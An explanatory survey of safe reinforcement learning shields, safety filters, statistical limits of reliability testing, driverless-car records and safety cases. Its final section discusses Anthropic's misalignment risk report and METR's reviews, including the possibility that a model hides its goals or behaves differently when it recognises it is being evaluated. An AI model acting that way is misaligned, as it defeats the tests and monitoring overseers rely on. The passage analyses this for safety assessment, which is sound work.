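*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As et al., 2026) starts from a policy that is safe but performs poorly, which could come from a simulator or old data. Its method, SOOPER, decides at every step whether the safe policy or a new one acts, whereas conformal policy control blends the two. SOOPER adds the cost so far to a pessimistic forecast of the remaining cost if the agent takes the new policy's action and then switches to the safe policy. If the sum is below the limit, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, the safe policy takes over.

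Suppose a run's total cost must not exceed 10 and it has reached 4 so far. If the forecast for the remaining cost is 5, the agent may continue, but if it is 7, the agent must hand over to a cautious policy. The actual rule also discounts later costs. The forecast includes a penalty for the model's uncertainty, which shrinks as data accumulate, so handovers become rarer. The agent practises in its learned model, where a run ends at the handover and earns only the reward that the cautious policy would be sure to achieve. This encourages the agent to find better routes that don't trigger a handover.

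The theorem guarantees, with high probability, that the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode and that performance approaches the optimum. It assumes a known norm bound, known Lipschitz constants and a starting policy that is safe under every plausible model. With a discount factor of 0.99, four state variables, β = 5, noise of 0.1 and a maximum cost of 1, the prescribed penalty adds nearly 15,000 to the cost at each step for each unit of uncertainty, so the agent would hand over control unless its model was almost perfect.

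Both teams tested their methods, at 60 decisions a second, on a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind tyres without hitting them. On average over five training runs, SOOPER roughly doubled the reward of its starting policy and stayed within the cost limit throughout. Over three runs, Vignola and colleagues' method also improved on its starting policy and stayed within the limit. Checking only the average prediction led to higher collision costs.

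On the car, both teams replaced the GP with an ensemble of neural networks and measured uncertainty by how much the networks disagreed. An ensemble has no kernel or norm, so no formula links its disagreement to the true error. The evidence for safety on hardware therefore comes from the runs themselves. Even if all five of SOOPER's runs stayed within the limit, they would rule out only failure rates above 45%, with 95% confidence.

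## Shields that block unsafe actions

SOOPER, the method that drove the race car, hands control to a cautious policy whenever the forecast cost is too high. A *shield* similarly protects any policy by checking each proposed action against a model of the world and replacing the dangerous ones. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) brought shields to reinforcement learning and stressed that they do not depend on the details of the learning algorithm. Engineers therefore don't have to verify a large neural network or train the policy to satisfy constraints, but they do need a correct model of the world.

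### When no risk is allowed

Suppose a delivery robot must never fall down a staircase, and engineers have a Markov decision process (MDP) that lists every possible outcome of every action. They can use the MDP to compute a classical shield.

1. Mark every bad state, here a fall.
2. Mark every state in which each available action has some chance of leading to a marked state.
3. Repeat step 2 until it marks nothing new.
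4. In each unmarked state, allow only the actions whose possible outcomes are all unmarked.

Every unmarked state has at least one allowed action, because otherwise step 2 would have marked it. A robot that starts in an unmarked state therefore stays in unmarked states and never falls. The shield also interferes as little as possible. A blocked action has some chance of leading to a marked state, from which no policy can rule out a fall. A policy with zero risk never takes such an action, so the shield never changes that policy's behavior.

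The calculation ignores how large the probabilities are. If every setting of an infusion pump carries a one-in-a-billion risk of an overdose, step 2 marks every state and the shield allows no action. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) extends the classical shield to such cases by allowing only the actions that keep the risk at its minimum. When there is only one such action, as is often the case, the shield controls the pump and the learned policy has no influence.

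### Allowing a small risk

The usual remedy is the *δ-shield*, which allows an action if

δ · (lowest risk achievable after the action) ≤ lowest risk achievable before it

With δ = 0.5, an action may at most double the risk. Heck and colleagues use a small MDP to show that this rule does not limit the total risk. Suppose a robot passes three junctions. At each of the first two, it can take a risk-free detour or a shortcut with a 10% chance of a crash. At the third, the chance of a crash is 10% whatever it does. The safest route therefore has a 10% risk, so the limit at the first junction is 20%.

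| Short cuts taken | Risk of a crash |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| One | 19% |
| Two | 27.1% |

At the first junction, the lowest achievable risk is 10%, rising to 19% if the robot takes the short cut. With δ = 0.5, the shield allows the short cut because half of 19% is below 10%. The numbers at the second junction are the same, so the shield allows that short cut too, and the total risk exceeds the limit. If δ is above 0.53, the shield blocks both short cuts, although taking one would be acceptable. No value of δ works, because the right decision at the second junction depends on what the robot did at the first.

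### Why no shield can do everything

A shield with memory solves the robot's problem, but Heck and colleagues prove that memory is not enough in general. For any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is an MDP in which no shield can keep every policy within the limit without changing some policy that already meets it.

In an example with a limit of 50%, a coin toss sends a drone north or south. On each side, the drone can choose a safe route or one on which it always crashes.

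| Route in the north | Route in the south | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 0% |
| Crash | Safe | 50% |
| Safe | Crash | 50% |
| Crash | Crash | 100% |

The policy that crashes only in the north and the policy that crashes only in the south both meet the limit, so the shield must allow the crash route on each side. But then it also allows the policy that crashes on both sides, because when the drone is in the north, the shield has no information about what the policy would have done in the south. For other limits, the proof adds a fixed chance of harm or safety before the coin toss.

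The difficulty disappears if the agent declares its plans. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a risk budget. With each action, the agent must assign a budget to every possible next state, and the average of these budgets must not exceed its current budget. Before the coin toss, the drone could assign 100% to the north and 0% to the south, or the reverse, but not 100% to both. Under mild assumptions, this shield allows exactly the safe policies. This is consistent with the theorem because the declared budgets give the shield information about branches that the drone never visits.

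Having to choose a budget for every possible next state makes learning harder for the agent. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Le Court et al., 2025) used a similar budget for MDPs with known probabilities. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) compared that shield with a simpler one that divides the total risk among the time steps. The simpler shield earned more reward in all four test environments (26.3 against 19.0 in one), probably because its agent did not have to choose a budget for each next state.

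### Optimistic, pessimistic and saturated shields

Without such declarations, a shield has to make an assumption about the branches it cannot observe. Heck and colleagues' *optimistic shield* assumes the safest possible behaviour there, so it never interferes with a safe policy but can allow an unsafe one. It adds up the extra risk in each choice so far, weighted by the probability of reaching that choice. The robot may add 10 points to its minimum risk of 10%. The first short cut adds 9 points and the second would add 0.9 · 9 = 8.1, so the shield correctly blocks the second. For the drone, the crash route adds 50 points on either side, which is just within the limit, so the shield wrongly allows it on both.

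The *pessimistic shield* assumes the most dangerous behaviour on unseen branches. The robot's worst possible risk is 27.1%, so it must first lower this risk by 7.1 points. A detour at the first junction lowers it by 8.1 points, after which the robot may take the second short cut. The shield blocks a short cut at the first junction because the robot might later take another. It also blocks both of the drone's crash routes. Every policy the shield allows is safe, but it blocks more than necessary.

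A *saturated shield* is safe, but allowing any additional policy would make it unsafe. For the drone, one saturated shield allows the crash route only in the north and another only in the south. Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield always exists, but they have no general algorithm for finding one.

They instead start from the classical shield and go through a log of the agent's choices one at a time, permitting each choice if the most dangerous policy allowed would still meet the limit. The order matters because permitting the crash route in the north rules it out in the south. The shield can also collect its log during use, but it must wait until a run ends before adding permissions. If it added them immediately, it would permit the northern crash on runs that go north and the southern crash on runs that go south, for a total risk of 100%.

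The experiments used two drone delivery maps, a slippery corridor with a pit, and a power management problem. The table shows the share of actions allowed and the resulting risk for an agent that pursues reward regardless of safety. The limit was 20%. The δ-shield is a version that limits the added risk instead of the ratio. The last column is for shields built from a log of a million steps.

| Task | Risk, no shield | Classical: allowed | δ-shield: allowed / risk | Built from log: allowed / risk |
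|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 12.5% | 2% | 74% / 12.5% | 97% / 12.5% |
| Power management | 47.9% | 77% | 100% / 47.9% | 91% / 9.7% |
| Drone, small map | 24.0% | 21% | 100% / 24.0% | 66% / 20.0% |
| Drone, large map | 91.2% | 16% | 92% / 13.9% | 74% / 20.0% |

The classical shield blocked 98% of the agent's actions in the corridor, although the agent met the limit without a shield. The δ-shield exceeded the limit in two tasks. On the large map, it stayed within the limit and allowed more actions than the constructed shield, but its rule did not guarantee this. The pessimistic shield allowed barely more actions than the classical one, and the optimistic shield let the risk on the large map rise to 58.6%.

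Shields built from logs work best for agents that repeat the same behavior. For an agent that flew at random over the small map, a million steps gave a shield no more permissive than the classical one. The shield was fast enough even while updating itself during use, handling at least 700 actions a second on models with up to 87,000 states.

### Control barrier functions

A robot's position and speed vary continuously, so engineers can't list its states one by one. In control engineering, the counterpart of a shield is a *safety filter*. One common type uses a *control barrier function* h, which is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. At every step the filter enforces

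h(next state) ≥ (1 − γ) · h(current state)

where γ is a setting above 0 and at most 1. If h is not negative now, it cannot be negative at the next step or at any later one. Let h be the distance to a wall and γ = 0.1. A robot 2 metres away may move to 1.8 metres, then to 1.62, and so on, without ever reaching the wall. In continuous time the condition becomes

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Among the commands that satisfy the inequality, the filter picks the one closest to the policy's proposal. If the command enters the equations of motion linearly, this is a small optimisation problem that a computer can solve many times a second.

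The guarantee also requires that a permitted command always exists. Suppose a car travels towards a wall at 20 metres per second, brakes at up to 5 metres per second squared, and runs its filter ten times a second. If h is the distance to the wall and γ = 0.1, the filter first intervenes 20 metres from the wall, but the car needs 40 metres to stop. Defining h as the distance to the wall minus the braking distance solves this, because h then stays constant under full braking.

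Other filters compute the largest set of states from which the system can still avoid failure. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that computation on a grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and that approximations may weaken the guarantee.

### Whether a filter lowers performance

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a sufficiently permissive safety filter does not reduce an agent's performance in the long run, although many researchers expected such filters to limit what an agent can learn. The filter keeps the system inside the largest set of states from which it can avoid failure forever, and changes an action only if that action might take the system out of the set.

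Every policy is safe behind this filter, and the filter leaves the best safe policy unchanged, so the highest reward achievable behind the filter is the highest that any safe policy can achieve. To the agent, the filtered environment is another MDP, so a learning algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs also converges here.

The theorem also assumes that every run starts inside the safe set, that rewards are bounded, that neither the world nor the filter changes over time, and that the same filter stays in place after training. It compares the agent only with zero-risk policies, so a policy that occasionally crashes may earn more reward. It does not cover how fast the agent learns. Heck and colleagues' theorem also rules out a general version of this result for risk limits above zero, unless the agent declares its budgets.

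Oh and colleagues tested two approximate filters on a simulated car, with two tasks and five training runs per task. One filter simulated each proposed action to check that the car could still stop afterwards, and it had no violations. The other used a neural network's estimate of safety and had some violations, though fewer than constrained policy optimisation or ordinary learning without a filter. Final rewards matched or exceeded those of the unfiltered methods. Because the first filter's checks and the tests both ran in simulation, its lack of violations is not evidence of how such a filter would perform when its model differs from reality.

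### Errors in the model

If the true risk of a short cut in the robot example is 15% instead of 10%, a single short cut gives a total risk of 23.5%, but the shield would still calculate 19% and allow it. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues report that shields built on a single estimate of each probability can violate their limits. Their method computes a range for each probability that contains the true value with high confidence, then designs the shield for the worst values in those ranges.

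Narrow ranges require a lot of data. Goodall and Belardinelli's guarantee for a learned model requires the agent to try every action in every state a number of times proportional to

(H/ε)² · S · ln(A·S/δ)

S and A are the numbers of states and actions, H is the number of steps the shield looks ahead, ε is the risk allowed per step, and δ is the failure probability. With 100 states, 4 actions, H = 10, δ = 0.01 and a total risk of 5% spread over 100 steps (ε = 0.0005), the agent must try each action about 400 billion times in each state if the unstated constant is 1. In tests on small environments, the shield still met its target in almost all cases, and the exceptions were mainly in the larger environments.

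*CAPSULE* (Narava, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applies a barrier function to an ensemble of neural networks that learned the dynamics of simulated walking and running robots from a million recorded steps. The robots had to obey speed limits. The resulting filter led to fewer violations than three methods that constrain expected cost, but did not eliminate them. One reason may be that the filter relaxes the barrier inequality when no command satisfies it. Its margin for uncertainty is also questionable, because the published formula subtracts the uncertainty from the predicted state. This is cautious only if lower values are more dangerous, which is not the case for a speed limit.

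### Errors in what the robot senses

A filter needs an accurate estimate of the current state as well as the dynamics. Suppose a filter limits a robot's speed towards a wall, in metres per second, to its distance from the wall in metres. If the robot's sensor overestimates the distance by 0.3 metres, the filter still permits a speed of 0.3 metres per second at contact. Delay has a similar effect, because a robot that moves at 2 metres per second and receives its position 0.2 seconds late is 0.4 metres beyond the position the filter uses. *Physical AI* adds that a failure in shared memory, power or state estimation can disable both the policy and its safeguard.

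If the sensor error never exceeds 0.3 metres, engineers can restore the guarantee by subtracting a 0.3-metre margin from the measured distance. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) applies a margin to errors in the dynamics and certifies it with e-values, the betting scores from statistical monitoring. But a margin that was large enough in tests may be too small elsewhere. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) points out that an agent's surroundings never exactly match the data used to build its model of perception errors.

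*Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (Rober, Jia and How, 2026) finds that filters with a simple margin tend to permit collisions with obstacles as state estimation error grows. Filters that require one command to be safe for every possible position are too cautious. If an obstacle might be slightly to the left or slightly to the right of the robot's path, neither way of steering round it is safe in both cases, so the robot makes little progress.

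Rober and colleagues compromise by assuming the worst case for the part of the motion that the command does not affect and using the estimated position for the rest. A further calculation can certify that the chosen command is safe if the bound on the sensor error is correct. They also trained a faster, less cautious version in which a neural network supplies the margin, but this version has no formal guarantee. They tested it on a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, with errors in the estimated position that had made the robot hit an obstacle when it used a standard barrier filter. With the learned version, the robot crossed the obstacle field.

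## Safety cases where failures must be very rare

A hospital can check a model's 10% error rate with 1,000 labelled X-rays. Aviation authorities expect a flight control system to fail catastrophically at most about once in a billion hours, and Americans drive roughly 100 million miles for every road death. Testing can in principle support claims about such rare failures, but the number of trials needed grows in inverse proportion to the failure rate.

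### Three divided by p

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, independently of the others. To claim with 95% confidence that its failure rate is at most p, developers need so many failure-free trials that a system with a rate of exactly p would have had at most a 5% chance of passing them all:

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. If the X-ray classifier made no errors on 1,000 cases, the hospital could claim an error rate of at most 0.3%. Claiming at most one error in a million would take three million cases without an error. One failure during the test raises the required number of trials to about 4.7/p, and two raise it to about 6.3/p.

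A system has a good chance of passing only if its true failure rate is far below the claimed rate p. A system whose true rate is half of p gets through 3/p trials without a failure only 22% of the time, while one whose rate is a tenth of p does so 74% of the time.

### A billion hours

For one failure in a billion hours, the formula gives three billion hours of testing, or about 340,000 years for a single machine. Ten thousand machines running continuously would take 34 years. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli at NASA made the calculation for a target ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure in a ten-hour flight. A system that just met this target would run for 1.14 million years on average before its first failure.

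They also examined three ways to shorten the test. One is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If this trend continued, 23 repairs would be enough for a flight system that handles ten inputs a second. But the later bugs cause failures so rarely that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

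Running the tests faster than real time helps only systems that receive few inputs. If a system handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 1.3 years. For an X-ray classifier, the difficulty is getting confirmed diagnoses. A computer can classify a million images quickly, but someone has to establish the correct answer for each one, which is much harder than obtaining the images.

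The third idea is redundancy. If two separately written programs fail independently, each with probability 10⁻⁵ in a given hour, both fail in the same hour with probability 10⁻¹⁰. Butler and Finelli object that experiments cannot confirm independence at such low failure rates, and that experiments with several versions of a program gave reasons to doubt it. Programmers may all make mistakes on the same difficult part of a specification.

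Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, argued that the most demanding reliability requirements are near or beyond the limit of what anyone can demonstrate. A simple Bayesian calculation shows how little a period without failures proves about future reliability. If every failure rate seemed equally plausible beforehand, a system that has run for t hours without failing will run for another s hours with probability t/(t + s). After one year without failure, it has a 50% chance of running for another year without failure and only a 9% chance of running for another ten.

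### Road deaths

Kalra and Paddock applied the same formula to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report. The US traffic death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years.

A test with no deaths is the best case, because any death lengthens it. To estimate a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to within 20%, a fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, with about 96 deaths along the way. That would take the same hundred cars 400 years. Injuries are much more common. Human drivers had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about four million injury-free miles would show that a fleet's injury rate was no worse than theirs. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test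 driving alone could not establish the safety of driverless cars before their release.

### Using what engineers already know

Road tests are rarely the only evidence. Engineers may also have simulated billions of miles of driving and verified a simple subsystem that stops the car when something goes wrong. Bayes' rule can combine this evidence with the road tests, but it needs a full prior distribution over failure rates. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, point out that when there are few or no failures, the result depends heavily on the shape of that distribution, and nobody can justify that shape in detail.

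Their method, *conservative Bayesian inference*, asks for much less. The assessor states a confidence θ that the failure rate X is at most an engineering goal ε, and a floor below which no car's rate could be, because tyres and engines also fail. The method then searches all the priors that fit these statements for the one that gives the least favourable answer. They prove that the worst prior has only two possible failure rates, one for a car that meets the goal and one for a car that does not. After n miles without a death, this gives

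P(X ≤ p) ≥ θe^(−nε) / ( θe^(−nε) + (1 − θ)e^(−np) )

The table shows how many miles the car must drive before the assessor can be 95% sure that it is at least as safe as human drivers. Here p is the human death rate, ε is a hundredth of p, and the floor is 10⁻¹⁵ per mile.

| Confidence before road tests that the car meets the goal | Miles needed with no deaths | Miles needed with one death |
|---|---|---|
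| 10% | 477 million | 2.0 billion |
| 50% | 273 million | 1.8 billion |
| 80% | 144 million | 1.6 billion |
| 90% | 69 million | 1.6 billion |
| 95% | 0 | 1.5 billion |

With 90% prior confidence, the road test is a quarter as long as Kalra and Paddock's, but with 10% it is longer than theirs, so prior knowledge does not always shorten the test. An assessor who starts with 95% confidence needs no road test, and the claim then depends entirely on the justification for that 95%. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the prior confidence on how many similar systems, verified in similar ways, later proved free of safety faults, but there have been few such systems for driverless cars.

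The last column is more surprising, because the ordinary calculation requires only 435 million miles after one death. The assessor's statements allow a car that meets the goal to be almost perfect, with a death rate at the floor. A death would be nearly impossible for such a car, so one death is strong evidence that the car is bad. Assuming that a good car only just meets the goal is the most cautious choice when there are no deaths, but after one death it would reduce the requirement at 90% confidence from 1.6 billion miles to about 500 million. Zhao and colleagues warn that naive attempts at caution can produce overconfidence in this way.

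The method also assumes that each mile carries the same risk, independently of the others, and that neither the car nor its surroundings change. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise says that tests support a reliability claim only for the version of the software that was tested. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) tries to relax the assumption that nothing changes. It notes that when a car moves to a new area, assessors now tend to reuse all the old evidence or none of it, and proposes counting old miles at a reduced weight, which still has to be justified. At a weight of 0.2, for example, 100 million old miles would count as 20 million.

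The fleet can also grow in stages. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a scheme that uses the conservative bound to decide how far the fleet may drive next, so that few people are exposed to the risk while evidence is limited.

### The driverless-car record

Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service, has now driven almost as far as Kalra and Paddock's calculation requires. It reports 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel through the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

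| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any airbag deployed | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

The human crash rates come from police reports and mileage data for passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo weights these rates towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because busy districts have more crashes. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. Its own crash counts come from reports it must file under federal rules, and it publishes the data so that others can repeat the calculation.

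People do not report all crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human rate for injuries on the assumption that 32% go unreported. Without this correction, the reduction would still be about 74%. The other two rows have no such correction, which probably makes human drivers look safer than they are. The comparison does not adjust for time of day. It also covers all human drivers, including drunk and distracted ones, so it does not show how Waymo compares with a sober, attentive driver.

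The figures imply about three Waymo crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58. If we treat the human rate as exact, random variation in the Waymo count means the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. The reduction also depends on the type of crash, and was 96% for injury crashes at intersections but only 48% for rear-end crashes with injuries.

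Waymo called these results "unequivocal" when it announced them in September 2026. That is close to right for injuries on these streets, but not for deaths, where Waymo says it has not yet driven far enough to detect a significant difference. At the national rate, we would expect about three deaths in 271.3 million miles, so even driving that far without a death would fall just short of Kalra and Paddock's threshold. If all three of the most serious crashes had been fatal, the 95% upper limit on the rate of fatal crashes would be about 2.9 per 100 million miles. The national rate is also only a rough comparison, because it includes freeways and country roads. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have raised similar concerns, since the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance.

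The software has changed many times over these miles. Waymo pools data from all its releases because splitting the data would leave too few crashes to analyse, and it notes that researchers on earlier safety technologies did the same. The pooled record is good evidence about how the company develops and approves software, but weaker evidence about the current release, which may have driven only a small part of the distance.

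A new Waymo release would need to drive about 14 million miles without a serious crash to show that it was no worse than human drivers. Waymo's fleet drove roughly 50 million miles between the end of March and the end of June, so this would take about a month. Showing the same for deaths would take well over a year at that pace, and a release may not stay in use that long. Waymo therefore relies on a safety case to decide whether a new release is ready.

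### What a safety case contains

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. The developer states a main claim, divides it into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) explains that the claim has to be explicit because no system is dependable in every respect and under all conditions.

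For the hospital, the main claim could be that version 3 of the classifier, used to help radiologists read X-rays of adults at this hospital, does not lead to more missed diagnoses than radiologists working alone. Part of the case might look like this:

| Smaller claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| At least 90% of prediction sets contain the true diagnosis | 84 or fewer errors on 1,000 local cases | A new scanner or different patients |
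| Radiologists notice most of the omissions | A trial with the hospital's own radiologists | Readers who come to trust the sets too much |
| The hospital will notice if errors become more common | Continuous tests on a random sample of patients | Diagnoses that arrive late or never |
| The classifier in use is the one the hospital tested | Version records | An unannounced update from the supplier |

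The coverage bound supports only the first row, and the result of combining it with the second depends on how the two kinds of failure are related. Suppose the sets omit the true diagnosis for 10% of patients and radiologists reading alone would miss it for 5%. If these failures were independent, both would happen for 0.5% of patients. If the sets omitted the diagnosis in every case the radiologists would miss, both would happen for 5%. Butler and Finelli's objection to redundant software applies here too, although these failure rates are high enough for the hospital to measure how often the failures coincide.

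A shield would enter the safety case of an infusion pump as evidence that the pump cannot give an overdose. Suppose that the shield limits the risk to one in a million treatments if its model of the patient is correct, and that the engineers are 99% sure that it is. If a wrong model could lead to an overdose every time, the most they can claim is

0.99 · 0.000001 + 0.01 · 1 ≈ 1%

The doubt about the model contributes most to the result, and a better proof about the shield would not reduce that doubt. The engineers could improve the claim by testing the model further or by showing that even a wrong model would rarely cause harm. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) treats some uncertainty about any safety claim as inevitable and studies what an expert who is only partly sure of a claim can conservatively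 conclude.

A safety case can also be flawed because its writers want to reach a particular conclusion. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official inquiry, led by Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because its writers assumed the aircraft was safe. Reviewers therefore need enough independence and information to look for dangers that a safety case leaves out.

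### What current rules demand

Regulators and standards bodies mostly ask developers to choose suitable targets and give evidence for them. They rarely prescribe a failure rate or a confidence level for a learned model.

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness throughout their life (Article 15), and developers must state the accuracy in the instructions for use. Article 9 requires tests against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". Such a threshold is close to a target level α, but the Act sets no value for α and includes no failure probability δ. A hospital classifier could therefore meet these requirements with a threshold that its developer chose and an accuracy figure without a confidence bound. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026 to high-risk uses such as recruitment, and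 from August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

Aviation regulators come closest to requiring a guarantee. In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, which covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. The paper is guidance, not law, but its objectives include a quantified bound on how well a model generalises beyond its training data. A test on a million independent images could at best show that the error rate is below about three in a million, so for the most critical functions the rest of the aircraft would have to tolerate the model's errors.

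For cars, the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800 in December 2024. Manufacturers who follow it derive safety requirements for each AI component from the hazards of the whole vehicle and support them with an assurance argument, which is in effect part of a safety case. It sets no general error rate. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the older industrial standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating software at its strictest safety level, but also states that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

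In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance on medical devices that use AI. It recommends that manufacturers report performance with confidence intervals and give separate results for important groups of patients. Other FDA guidance lets a manufacturer get advance approval for a plan of future changes, including the tests that each new version must pass. Such a plan deals with updates more directly than pooling the results of many versions, but the recommendations are not binding, and they leave the acceptable error rate to be decided for each application.

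### Guaranteed Safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues propose that developers of powerful AI systems provide a quantitative safety guarantee built from three parts. A *world model* describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in the world model. The proof may show that harm is impossible in the model or only that its probability is below some limit.

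A proof can avoid the 3/p rule because it covers situations that nobody has tried. The shields described earlier are a small version of this idea, with a Markov decision process as the world model and a rule such as "never fall down the stairs" as the specification.

Critics mostly accept the logic but doubt that anyone can supply what the proofs require. Andrew Dickson's 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that a proof concerns symbols, so it is only as good as the match between those symbols and the physical world. For example, to prove that an AI system will not help cause a pandemic, researchers would need a far more detailed model of human biology than any that exists, along with data on the initial state of the world. Dickson also doubts that AI will overcome these obstacles soon.

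Dalrymple and colleagues allow for an imperfect world model, which can include uncertainty about itself. A verifier can then look for a bound that holds across all the plausible versions of the model. This is reasonable for a power grid or an infusion pump, where engineers already have good models and can list most of the hazards. It is less convincing for a general assistant that talks to millions of people. If the model covered everything those people might do, the verifier might have to forbid almost every answer, just as the classical shield blocks every pump setting when all of them carry some risk.

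Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set up a £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, to support the proposal. Dalrymple designed the programme, which develops tools for writing world models and checking proofs about them.

### A safety argument without a number

The companies that build the most capable language models currently state their conclusions about safety in words rather than as numerical probabilities. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing goals their developers did not intend. This safety case has eight main claims with supporting evidence. One is that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is "very unlikely". It is supported by four smaller claims, each concluding that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". These are based on experience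 with earlier models, experience with deliberately harmful training, the training that the current models received, and tests of the finished models.

The combined strength of four such reasons depends on whether a single cause could make them all wrong. Suppose a misaligned model had a 30% chance of getting past each of them. If the chances were independent, it would get past all four less than 1% of the time. If a model that was good at hiding its goals could defeat all four in the same way, the chance would still be 30%. The wording of the claims does not show which case is closer to the truth.

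There is also no obvious way to replace the words with a bound from test cases. The binomial check requires test cases to resemble future ones, but a model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. In that case, a million tests without a failure would mainly show how the model behaves in tests it recognises. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its argument and notes that models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes.

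METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument in October 2026 in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because they thought the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples missing from the public version, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

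Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, although it made no redactions. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive further data that the company had not published. It covered the danger that AI might greatly speed up AI research. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

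Because Anthropic wrote out its reasoning claim by claim, the reviewers could accept the conclusion while rejecting much of the support for it. The reason they found most convincing, limited capability, will stop holding if the models keep improving. A later safety case would then have to rely on the evidence about alignment and monitoring that METR considered weak.
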